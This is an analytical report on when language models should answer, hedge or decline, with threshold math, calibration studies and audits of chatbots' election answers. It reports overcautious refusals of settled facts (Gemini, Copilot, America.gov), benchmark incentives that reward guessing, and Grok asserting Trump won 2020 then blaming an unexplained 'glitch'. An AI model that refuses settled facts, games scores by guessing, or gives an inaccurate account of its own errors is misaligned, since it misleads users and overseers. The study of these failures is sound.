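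The researchers should label the same charts in several ways, including as results from other countries with strong and weak safeguards, and with the winning party swapped. For each label, the model should give separate numbers for how likely fraud was before it saw the charts, how much more likely the pattern is with fraud than without, and how likely fraud is afterward. The researchers could then check whether the three numbers fit Bayes' rule and whether the label changed the starting probability, the weight of the evidence or both. Swapping only the party should barely change the numbers.

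## When should a model answer, hedge or decline?

A model should answer plainly when it is confident enough to justify the risk of being wrong, and decline when even a cautious answer would probably mislead. It should hedge in cases between these two. The confidence it needs depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. Most tests of language models don't account for that harm, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess.

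### The threshold rule

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model answers with confidence *p*, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. The penalty that produces it is

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

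When *t* is 0, wrong answers lose no points, so the expected score for answering is *p*, and guessing scores better on average than declining whenever *p* is above 0. For example, a model with a 1% chance of being right gains 0.01 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model that states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

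### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers mostly train and test their models as if *t* were 0. By "hallucination" they mean a plausible falsehood from a model. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may mark "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

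If two models know the same things, but one declines when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on almost every benchmark because some of its guesses will be right. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, so they tend to keep those that make a model guess. Web search doesn't solve this. On election night in 2020, no search could have found the winner, but a test that marked answers only right or wrong would still have rewarded a model for naming one.

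The argument also covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A council election result printed by a single newspaper shortly before the knowledge cutoff is similar, though a model can sometimes guess the winner from the area's politics.

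An expanded version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table below apply the threshold rule to the paper's numbers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
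| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than before, but got only about six more right. Declining those questions was therefore the better choice if the penalty for each wrong answer was more than about a tenth of a point.

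The same paper tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from fixing the problem. Each of four models answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined if they didn't.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score without check (penalty 1) | Score with check (penalty 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
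| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored higher with the check when the scoring deducted a point for each error, even though its accuracy fell. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have left the check out.

The proposed remedy is to print the penalty in the instructions of mainstream tests, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam. Printing it is not enough by itself. When the instructions set the threshold at 0.75 or 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3.)

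### Is guessing a matter of incentives?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of its own knowledge, so it can't detect when it lacks a fact. In their view, rewarding it for declining only teaches it another pattern of words. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to decline if the claim fails. They report that this prevented all false answers in their tests.

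Kalai and colleagues accept part of this. They show that a well-calibrated model straight from pretraining must make errors, but that errors are avoidable in principle, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In a more practical example, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no external checker, and it would have got most of those wrong. It makes little difference to a user whether this is self-knowledge or a learned pattern, as long as the model declines when it should.

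Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger for recent events. Nothing inside a model can indicate that a president left office after its training ended. An external source can, but a database of established facts would be little help on election night, except as a reason to decline.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented references without measuring them separately. A model may invent a reference because it can't recall the real one or because training rewarded it for never declining. The 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply to each is different.

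As the *Nature* paper acknowledges, people who use chatbots almost never state how bad a wrong answer would be. A model that behaves well when the instructions include "errors cost 3 points" still has to work out the penalty when somebody types "who won?".

In the author's judgement, the incentive argument is a better explanation of how often models guess than of why they are ever wrong. A change in instructions took GPT-5-mini from declining 63% of the questions to declining almost none, which would be hard to explain if the architecture determined how often it guesses.

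### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of holding back:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So the best current models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer, which is further evidence that developers have a choice.

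The name is easy to misread, because a rate of 59% does not mean 59% of the answers are false. The following example uses two imaginary models that each face 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 33% |

Model A has the higher hallucination rate, but a user who gets an answer from it is much less likely to be misled. With a penalty of 1, it scores 84 points and Model B scores 20. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy. It shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't measure calibration because it leaves out the confidence a model states.

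In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer the same 100 trivia questions and give a confidence figure for each answer. They removed one question whose answer is disputed. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek answered 91% correctly and Sonnet 92%.

The models' stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.042, about half the 0.083 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy every time. But DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, which is too few to say much about how they behave when they are wrong.

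Other ways of getting a confidence figure worked less consistently. When the researchers showed DeepSeek its own answers and asked how likely each was to be true, it gave an average of 78%, well below its real accuracy. Rewording that request moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold, so a chatbot that declines below that threshold would answer or decline some questions depending on how a programmer worded the request.

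Asking a model the same question several times was the weakest method. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, three further attempts all matched the wrong answer. The check in the *Nature* experiment uses the same idea and helped there, but it would be a poor guide to recent events. A model trained on text from 2024 will name the 2024 office-holder every time, and that repetition shows only that its training data was consistent.

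### Does confidence follow what a model knows?

A model can look well calibrated by judging how hard a question is for models in general. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which this shortcut fails. They took copies of three open models saved at different points in training and picked out the questions that one copy answered correctly and another incorrectly. A question's general difficulty is the same for both copies, so only a method that detects which questions each copy can answer will assign higher confidence to the copy that answered correctly.

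One method measures confidence by adding up the probabilities that a model gives to different wordings of its answer. For Marin, an 8-billion-parameter model, this method ranked right answers to *Jeopardy!* questions above wrong ones 88.6% of the time. A small add-on that the researchers had trained on the same copies of the model they were testing scored 89.0%. On the questions where the copies differed, however, the method scored 76.0% and the add-on 82.5%. The method's confidence followed the model's knowledge only loosely, which its good overall score had hidden. Training a single add-on on several copies narrowed the gap.

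Wang and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, using trivia and biomedical questions, so the results don't describe a current chatbot. They still matter to developers who update one. If developers add a year of news to a model and keep the old method of estimating its confidence, they can't assume that the estimates will still be calibrated.

None of these three tests isolates recent facts. The published AA-Omniscience rates combine all questions, and Meyer and colleagues exclude claims whose truth changes over time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) comes closer. It mixes questions about events after a model's cutoff with questions about invented things, obscure facts and material missing from the prompt, and it scores both calibration and restraint.

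The news test by Pęzik and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on recent facts. In it, GPT-OSS-120B's answers about events after its knowledge dropped off earned about 14% of the available marks. If that means a 14% chance of being right, then under the threshold rule the model should answer only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.16 points.

### Training a model to state its confidence

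*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models hold usable information about their own reliability. OpenAI's 2023 calibration curves for GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model tries out answers and a reward makes the better ones more probable. Developers have since replaced these models, but the reason for the damage is still relevant. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expressing confidence accurately does not increase the reward.

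Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method works like this:

1. The model receives a question whose answer is known. It reasons, then writes an answer and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1.
2. A program checks the answer and sets *y* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates the reward, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty.
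4. Training makes attempts with higher rewards more probable, and the process repeats with other questions.

The reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating *p* = *q*. The expected reward is then *q*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure that choice, because a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score.

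On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles, the method reduced expected calibration error to 0.03 with no loss of accuracy, compared with 0.37 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also improved calibration on kinds of questions not included in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

Newer methods separate the two tasks more sharply. According to Meyer and colleagues, ORCE (2026) trains the answer and the confidence separately and teaches the model to rank its answers in the right order. SuffiCE addresses a different weakness by training models on incomplete evidence.

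Like SuffiCE, the other methods need questions with known answers, which limits how much they help with recent events. A model may learn to be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, then still state 90% confidence two years later about facts that have changed. Developers could reduce the problem by training the model on questions from after the cutoff, with the date supplied, and rewarding it for searching or stating low confidence.

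### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 text ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

According to the document, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The warning should be clearer when the uncertainty or the stakes are higher. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and give percentages only if asked. It should also try to resolve the uncertainty before reporting it. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved reply, the model searches the web and gives a dated estimate, while in the rejected one it states a 2022 census figure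 as the current population.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the ranking. The August update clarifies how a model should handle a false or unsupported premise, the problem that arose when users asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. It also adds a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 text that its models do not yet fully meet them.

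A ranking of outcomes can't by itself tell a model when to hedge, since the model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. For that, the outcomes need values. These are illustrative ones that respect OpenAI's order:

| | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

With confidence *p*, a plain answer is worth 4*p* − 3 on average, a hedged one is worth 2*p* − 1.2, and declining is worth 0. A model with these values should therefore decline below 60% confidence, hedge between 60% and 90%, and answer plainly above 90%. The middle range exists only because hedging reduces the harm of a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right answer. If a hedged right answer were worth only 0.3, hedging would never be the best choice.

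OpenAI's ranking has a weakness for claims about unfolding events, because it scores an answer by how things turned out. A chatbot that announced on election night that Biden had won would have earned the top rank for a confident right answer. But it would have been badly overconfident, since the evidence that night supported perhaps a 55% to 75% chance of a Biden win. Anyone who uses the ranking to train or grade a model should therefore average over many such questions.

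### What overhedging costs

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges 8 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. A hedged answer then has a 36% chance of being right (8 of 22), and an unhedged answer has a 92% chance (72 of 78). If the model hedges all 100 answers, each has the same 80% chance of being right, and the reader can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

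OpenAI has treated excess caution as a fault in its product. According to its release notes, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in response to users' complaints. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing". Pursuing both aims is sensible, because a developer who simply removed hedges would remove the useful ones too.

Declining to answer can also mislead, because it can give the user a reason to doubt a settled fact. Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot declines half of all open questions and 5% of settled ones. The user is 90% sure that the result of an election is settled, asks who won, and gets no answer. By Bayes' rule, the user should now think there is a 53% chance that the result is open, even though the chatbot has said nothing false.

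The threshold rule should therefore charge for declining when the model could have given a good answer. If declining costs *d* points, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{L-d}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, adding a penalty of 1 for declining lowers the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 50%. Even with no penalty for declining, a model with 99.9% confidence in who won the 2020 US election should decline only if a wrong answer is more than 999 times as bad as a right one is good. Some chatbots have declined to answer that question, and uncertainty about the result can't justify it.

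### Stakes and checking

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The *Nature* paper contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little damage, with an error about how much weight a lift can carry. The harm also depends on whether the user notices the mistake before acting on it. If users catch a share *k* of the errors in time, and a caught error does no harm, the effective penalty is (1 − *k*)*L*. The values below are again illustrative.

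| Situation | Harm of an error (*L*) | Errors caught in time | Effective penalty | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone idly asks who leads a council count | 1 | None | 1 | 50% |
| A reporter asks who won and gets a link to the official count | 9 | Two thirds | 3 | 75% |
| The same reporter gets no source | 9 | None | 9 | 90% |
| A voter asks for their polling place just before it closes | 99 | None | 99 | 99% |

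A model can answer at lower confidence if it cites a source, because the user can then check for errors. This only helps if people open the link, so a developer who wants to rely on it should measure how many do. When a voter asks for their polling place and has no time to check the answer, the model should look up the official location before answering. If it can't, it should refer the voter to the election office, since even a 95% chance of being right isn't good enough.

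The stakes of a question should affect the confidence threshold for answering, but not the model's confidence. A developer who worries that questions about the 2020 election are sensitive and that a mistake would be harmful may set the threshold at 99%. A model that is 99.9% sure that Biden won should still answer.

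## How have chatbots answered questions about elections?

Widely used chatbots have named Trump as the winner of the 2020 US election, declined to name any winner, and given different users different answers on the same morning. Counts, audits and courts had settled the result long before, so doubt about it can't excuse these failures. On practical questions, such as how to register to vote, five audits of chatbots in 2026 reported results ranging from no factual errors to flaws in 90% of answers.

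### Alexa, Gemini and Copilot

In October 2023, The Washington Post reported that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had answered questions about fraud in the 2020 election by saying that massive fraud had stolen it. Alexa cited Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives. Amazon said these answers were errors that Alexa had given only a few times. In 2024, when asked who had won the 2020 election, Alexa sometimes replied with Trump's lead in the contest for the Republican nomination. Alexa did not yet run on a large language model. It mostly looked answers up, so its false claim came from repeating a bad source, which a chatbot with web search can also do.

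In June 2024, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both avoided answering the question "Who won the 2020 U.S. presidential election?" According to The Decoder, Google said that Gemini avoids questions about election results everywhere in the world. Microsoft planned to send some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot for the 2024 vote.

Google's account fits what researchers saw in Britain. For *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, the Reuters Institute put 100 questions to three chatbots in the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024. Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered and was right 78% of the time. A rule against giving any election results is defensible while officials are still counting, but it also withholds four-year-old results that the model could give correctly.

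Copilot answered some users but not others. A mailing-list post of 10 June, *Google and Microsoft AI and political elections* (Miles, 2024), quotes a news report in which Copilot replied, "Looks like I can't respond to this topic," and suggested searching on Bing. When Miles tried it, Copilot replied that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232.

### Grok and the "glitch"

In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user on X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election." Claridge (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* that Grok then cited vote spikes, gaps in the custody of mail ballots and discrepancies in partial audits. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, first reported the answer.

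Grok's "I believe" was only a weak hedge. Believing that Trump won the 2020 election means thinking it more than 50% likely, and by 2025 the evidence supported a probability well under 0.1%. Grok also gave reasons, which made its answer more persuasive than the wrong name alone would have been.

When Claridge's magazine, *Holyrood*, asked Grok what had happened, its reply attributed the false answer to "a brief glitch or anomaly". The reply added that hostile prompts can trick Grok into playing a role and that xAI had quickly patched the problem. By then Grok was naming Biden and listing sources. But a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is also predicted text, and there is no evidence that Grok had access to xAI's records. It is therefore still unknown why Grok gave the false answer or why it stopped.

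### America.gov changes its answer twice

The Trump administration's chatbot, America.gov, runs on Gemini and Grok and helps people find government services. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) describes how its answers changed over two days. On Tuesday 29 September, it named Biden as the winner in 2020, contradicting the president.

At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It also declined to discuss the attack on the Capitol or Barack Obama's birthplace. It refused to answer the same questions from an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Rewording a question sometimes changed the response. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again telling her that Biden had won.

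David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered three innocent explanations. The questions might be borderline too political for the models, so their responses vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the questions differently. Or the site might be reusing stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the site's restrictions might also steer answers towards what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

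It seems unlikely that the whole pattern arose from independent chance on each question. If every sensitive question had an even chance of being refused, two people asking three questions each would get six refusals only once in 64 attempts. A shared cause is more plausible. It could be a new instruction, one of the two models or a stored answer, but none of these is established. Only the people who run the site could settle this, by publishing its instructions and logs.

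### False assertions, refusals and inconsistency

| Product and date | Question | Response | Type of error | Is the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, October 2023 | Questions about fraud in 2020 | Fraud had stolen the election | False assertion | Partly: it cited an unreliable site |
| Alexa, 2024 | Who won in 2020? | Sometimes gave Trump's lead for the 2024 nomination | Inconsistency | No |
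| Gemini, June 2024 | Who won in 2020? | Declined | Refusal | Yes: Google's policy |
| Copilot, June 2024 | Who won in 2020? | Declined for some users, named Biden for another | Refusal and inconsistency | Partly: Microsoft was redirecting some election questions |
| Grok, November 2025 | A user's question on X | Trump had won; later named Biden | False assertion and inconsistency | No |
| America.gov, September 2026 | Who won in 2020? | Biden; then refusals for some users; then Biden | Refusal and inconsistency | No |

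Copilot and America.gov sometimes named Biden and sometimes declined to answer, so a missing fact can't explain the refusals. This inconsistency also makes failures easy to miss. If a chatbot fails one time in ten, a reporter who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 22 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing a failure.

### Results on election night

On election day in November 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT tell people who asked about results to check news agencies such as the AP and Reuters. OpenAI later counted about two million such responses on that day and the next. Referring people to the news is a good answer while the result is still open, but once the AP had called the race for Trump early on 6 November, a reply with only the referral would have left out a well-supported fact.

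OpenAI's plan for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 went further. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would use the AP's race calls, and that an Election Operations Center would watch for misinformation and misuse until officials had counted every vote. WPXI published the story on the morning of the election, before any results, so it does not show how ChatGPT performed.

Relying on the AP is sensible because its calls are almost always right. But the AP is occasionally overconfident, as it was when it called Arizona early in 2020, and a chatbot that repeats such a call as plain fact is overconfident too.

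### The audits of 2026

Chatbots did poorly in early tests on voters' questions. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated 130 answers from five models in early 2024 and judged about half inaccurate.

Five larger audits appeared between May and October 2026. The company Forum AI described its test of news answers in *Introducing NewsBench*, and the nonprofit States United published *AI and Elections* in August. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, and reported the results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In October, Gardner (2026) announced results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported a Washington Post test in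 *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.

| Audit | Sample | Questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | 12,542 answers from 4 chatbots | News and policy, including elections | A factual error, a partisan lean or a foreign state-controlled source | 90% of election answers |
| States United, August | 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI; 3 states; January–February 2026 | Basic voter questions | A verifiably false claim | 0% |
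| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, September | 2,400 answers from 6 models; 10 states; mid-June 2026 | Voter questions and leading questions, in English and Spanish | A wrong, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% of English answers to voter questions |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | An October sample from a project with 151,872 answers from 7 products | Common Google searches about 63 close races | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% of answers on how to vote |
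| The Washington Post, October | More than 3,000 voter guides from 6 chatbots | A guide to the ballot at a given address | The wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named a district |

### Why the results run from 0% to 90%

Forum AI's 90% failure rate counts answers with a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one factual error, so about 54% of answers failed only because of a partisan lean or a poor source. Many of the prompts invited opinion, such as "voter ID laws protect democracy", which has no official answer to check against. Forum AI scored the answers with AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

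States United's 0% has a much narrower meaning because its researchers checked individual claims, such as a registration deadline, against official websites. In their first round, in September and October 2025, they found errors in 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. The improvement is real, but the second round was partly easier to pass because Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links in February 2026. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which couldn't get a deadline wrong because they made no claims about deadlines.

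Even if all the remaining 323 responses had contained text and been independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. The study also didn't count omissions as errors, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop, in *AI is getting better at election facts*, that a voter who sees two names assumes only two people are running. Each name may be correct, but the answer implies more confidence in the list than is justified.

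The failure rate in the Post's results depends on how missing answers are counted. The chatbots named no congressional district for 48% of addresses, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. Across all the guides, about 11% gave a wrong district, 41% gave the right one and 48% gave none. An auditor could fairly report a failure rate of 11% of all guides, 22% of those that named a district, or 59% if missing answers count as failures. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, instead reported that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%, which counts missing answers as wrong ones.

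ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often in the Post's test because they usually named no district. Under the threshold rule, that may have been the right choice, since a wrong district leads a voter to study candidates who aren't on their ballot. Giving the official lookup tool at the top of the reply would have been better still.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court. In Arizona, voters used to have five business days after an election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. For 2026 they have five calendar days, and every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a wrong or missing date on the envelope cannot by itself disqualify a mail ballot. Each of the six models missed this in at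 least one language.

These mistakes are to be expected when old pages greatly outnumber new ones. DeepSeek's model described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses. Only about a third of the few answers without citations, for which the model had probably not searched, were complete. Searching could also lead to errors, as when ChatGPT put voters in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it copied a mistake from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated.

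A model can also leave out an exception that it mentions when asked directly. In Utah, officials can still verify a mail ballot by its signature if the voter forgets to add a four-digit identification number. When asked directly about that rule, the models mentioned the exception in 10 of 12 answers, but they mentioned it in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail.

### The differences between products

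Comparing the same product across audits makes the results look much less contradictory.

| Product | Forum AI: answers with a factual error, all topics | Institute for Strategic Dialogue: English answers not fully accurate and complete | Innovating for the Public Good: wrong or outdated on voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 9% | 11% | 1 in 10 |
| Claude | 41% | 36% | 1 in 3 |

The three measures differ, so the numbers are close partly by luck. The ranking is stronger evidence, because three teams with different questions and scoring methods all found that Claude made several times as many errors as ChatGPT. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the free version of each product, which for Claude was Sonnet 4.6. Their result is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's strongest models, but it does cover what a voter without a subscription would probably have used.

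Chatbots also did worse in Spanish than in English, which a test in English alone would miss. In the same study, 71% of answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more conditions and deadlines. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

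### What the companies replied

Anthropic responded to Forum AI by asking to review the audit's data, and said that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views evenly. The request is reasonable because the audit relies on AI judges, but it doesn't address the factual errors. The other three companies did not comment. OpenAI and Anthropic also disputed parts of the findings from Innovating for the Public Good, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story.

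The replies to the Post were more specific. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. OpenAI also said ChatGPT displays its sources so that people can judge their reliability. Google said its systems check claims against trusted data.

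The partnerships are a fair objection to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, which took place in June and accessed five of the six models through programming interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully reflect the new arrangements. The objection is weaker against the Post, which tested the chatbots in the final weeks of the campaign and still found that Claude gave wrong answers for more than one address in five.

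Displaying sources helps readers only if they can use them to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to hide factual errors. In its test, Claude's sources had the highest average quality, but 41% of Claude's answers contained an error. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the number or type of sources.

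### Confidence, which the audits barely measured

None of the five headline figures measures calibration, because they leave out how confidently each answer was worded. A chatbot that states an outdated deadline as certain can receive the same mark as one that gives the same deadline but adds "this rule may have changed this year."

De la Fuente and colleagues describe "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, and they urge developers to make models express appropriate uncertainty. But their scale puts "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete" answers in a single category below fully accurate ones, so training a model to score well on it might remove useful hedges as well as omissions.

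The same difficulty affects the study's test of leading questions, such as whether an FBI investigation confirmed fraud in 2020. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in only 1%, a strong result on well-known falsehoods. But the study counts it as a weakness that five of the six models failed to refute a question about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina. One prompt on that subject asked why the state still allows voting by mail after the real fraud in its ninth congressional district in 2018. Another asked how many other elections such fraud might have influenced without anyone knowing. Flatly rejecting either premise would be overconfident.

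The Post found that most chatbots warned users that their guides might be wrong, usually below hundreds of words of confident detail. A voter can't tell from a blanket warning which line of the guide to check.

Auditors could measure calibration with the same questions by noting how each answer expressed its confidence, then comparing the share of correct answers among those with and without a hedge. If none of the 900 English answers to voters' questions in the June test had contained a hedge, and readers had taken them all as certain, the models would have been overconfident by about 12 percentage points. That figure counts only wrong and outdated answers as errors, and including incomplete ones would raise it to 29.

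All five audits also asked their questions before the midterms, when most of the correct answers were already on an official website, so they reveal little about how chatbots handle a count in progress. Gardner said that her group would ask about winners, legal disputes and final results after the vote. "Too early to call" can be the best answer at 10 p.m. but a poor one the next morning, so to test calibration on those questions, the group would need to record the time of each answer and the evidence published by then.

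## How should a model treat a claim that is settled but still disputed?

A model should state a settled claim plainly and report the dispute as a separate fact. If asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, it should answer that Joe Biden did, even though Donald Trump, who is president again, still denies it. Knowing which disputed claims are settled is harder, because institutions have sometimes declared a question closed before there was enough evidence.

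Disagreement is informative only when it depends on the evidence. Clearer data would lead most virologists to agree on where a virus came from, but voters who split along party lines over who won an election would probably have split in much the same way if the count had come out differently.

### Tests of a settled claim

Four questions help to decide whether a disputed claim is settled.

1. Does decisive evidence exist? Evidence is decisive if it would almost certainly look different were the claim false. A hand count of paper ballots is decisive about what the ballots say, while an opinion poll is not.
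2. Have independent people checked it, including some who wanted a different answer? People who share a motive can share a mistake.
3. Has anyone examined the objections themselves? A court that dismisses a case because the plaintiff had no right to bring it leaves the allegations unexamined.
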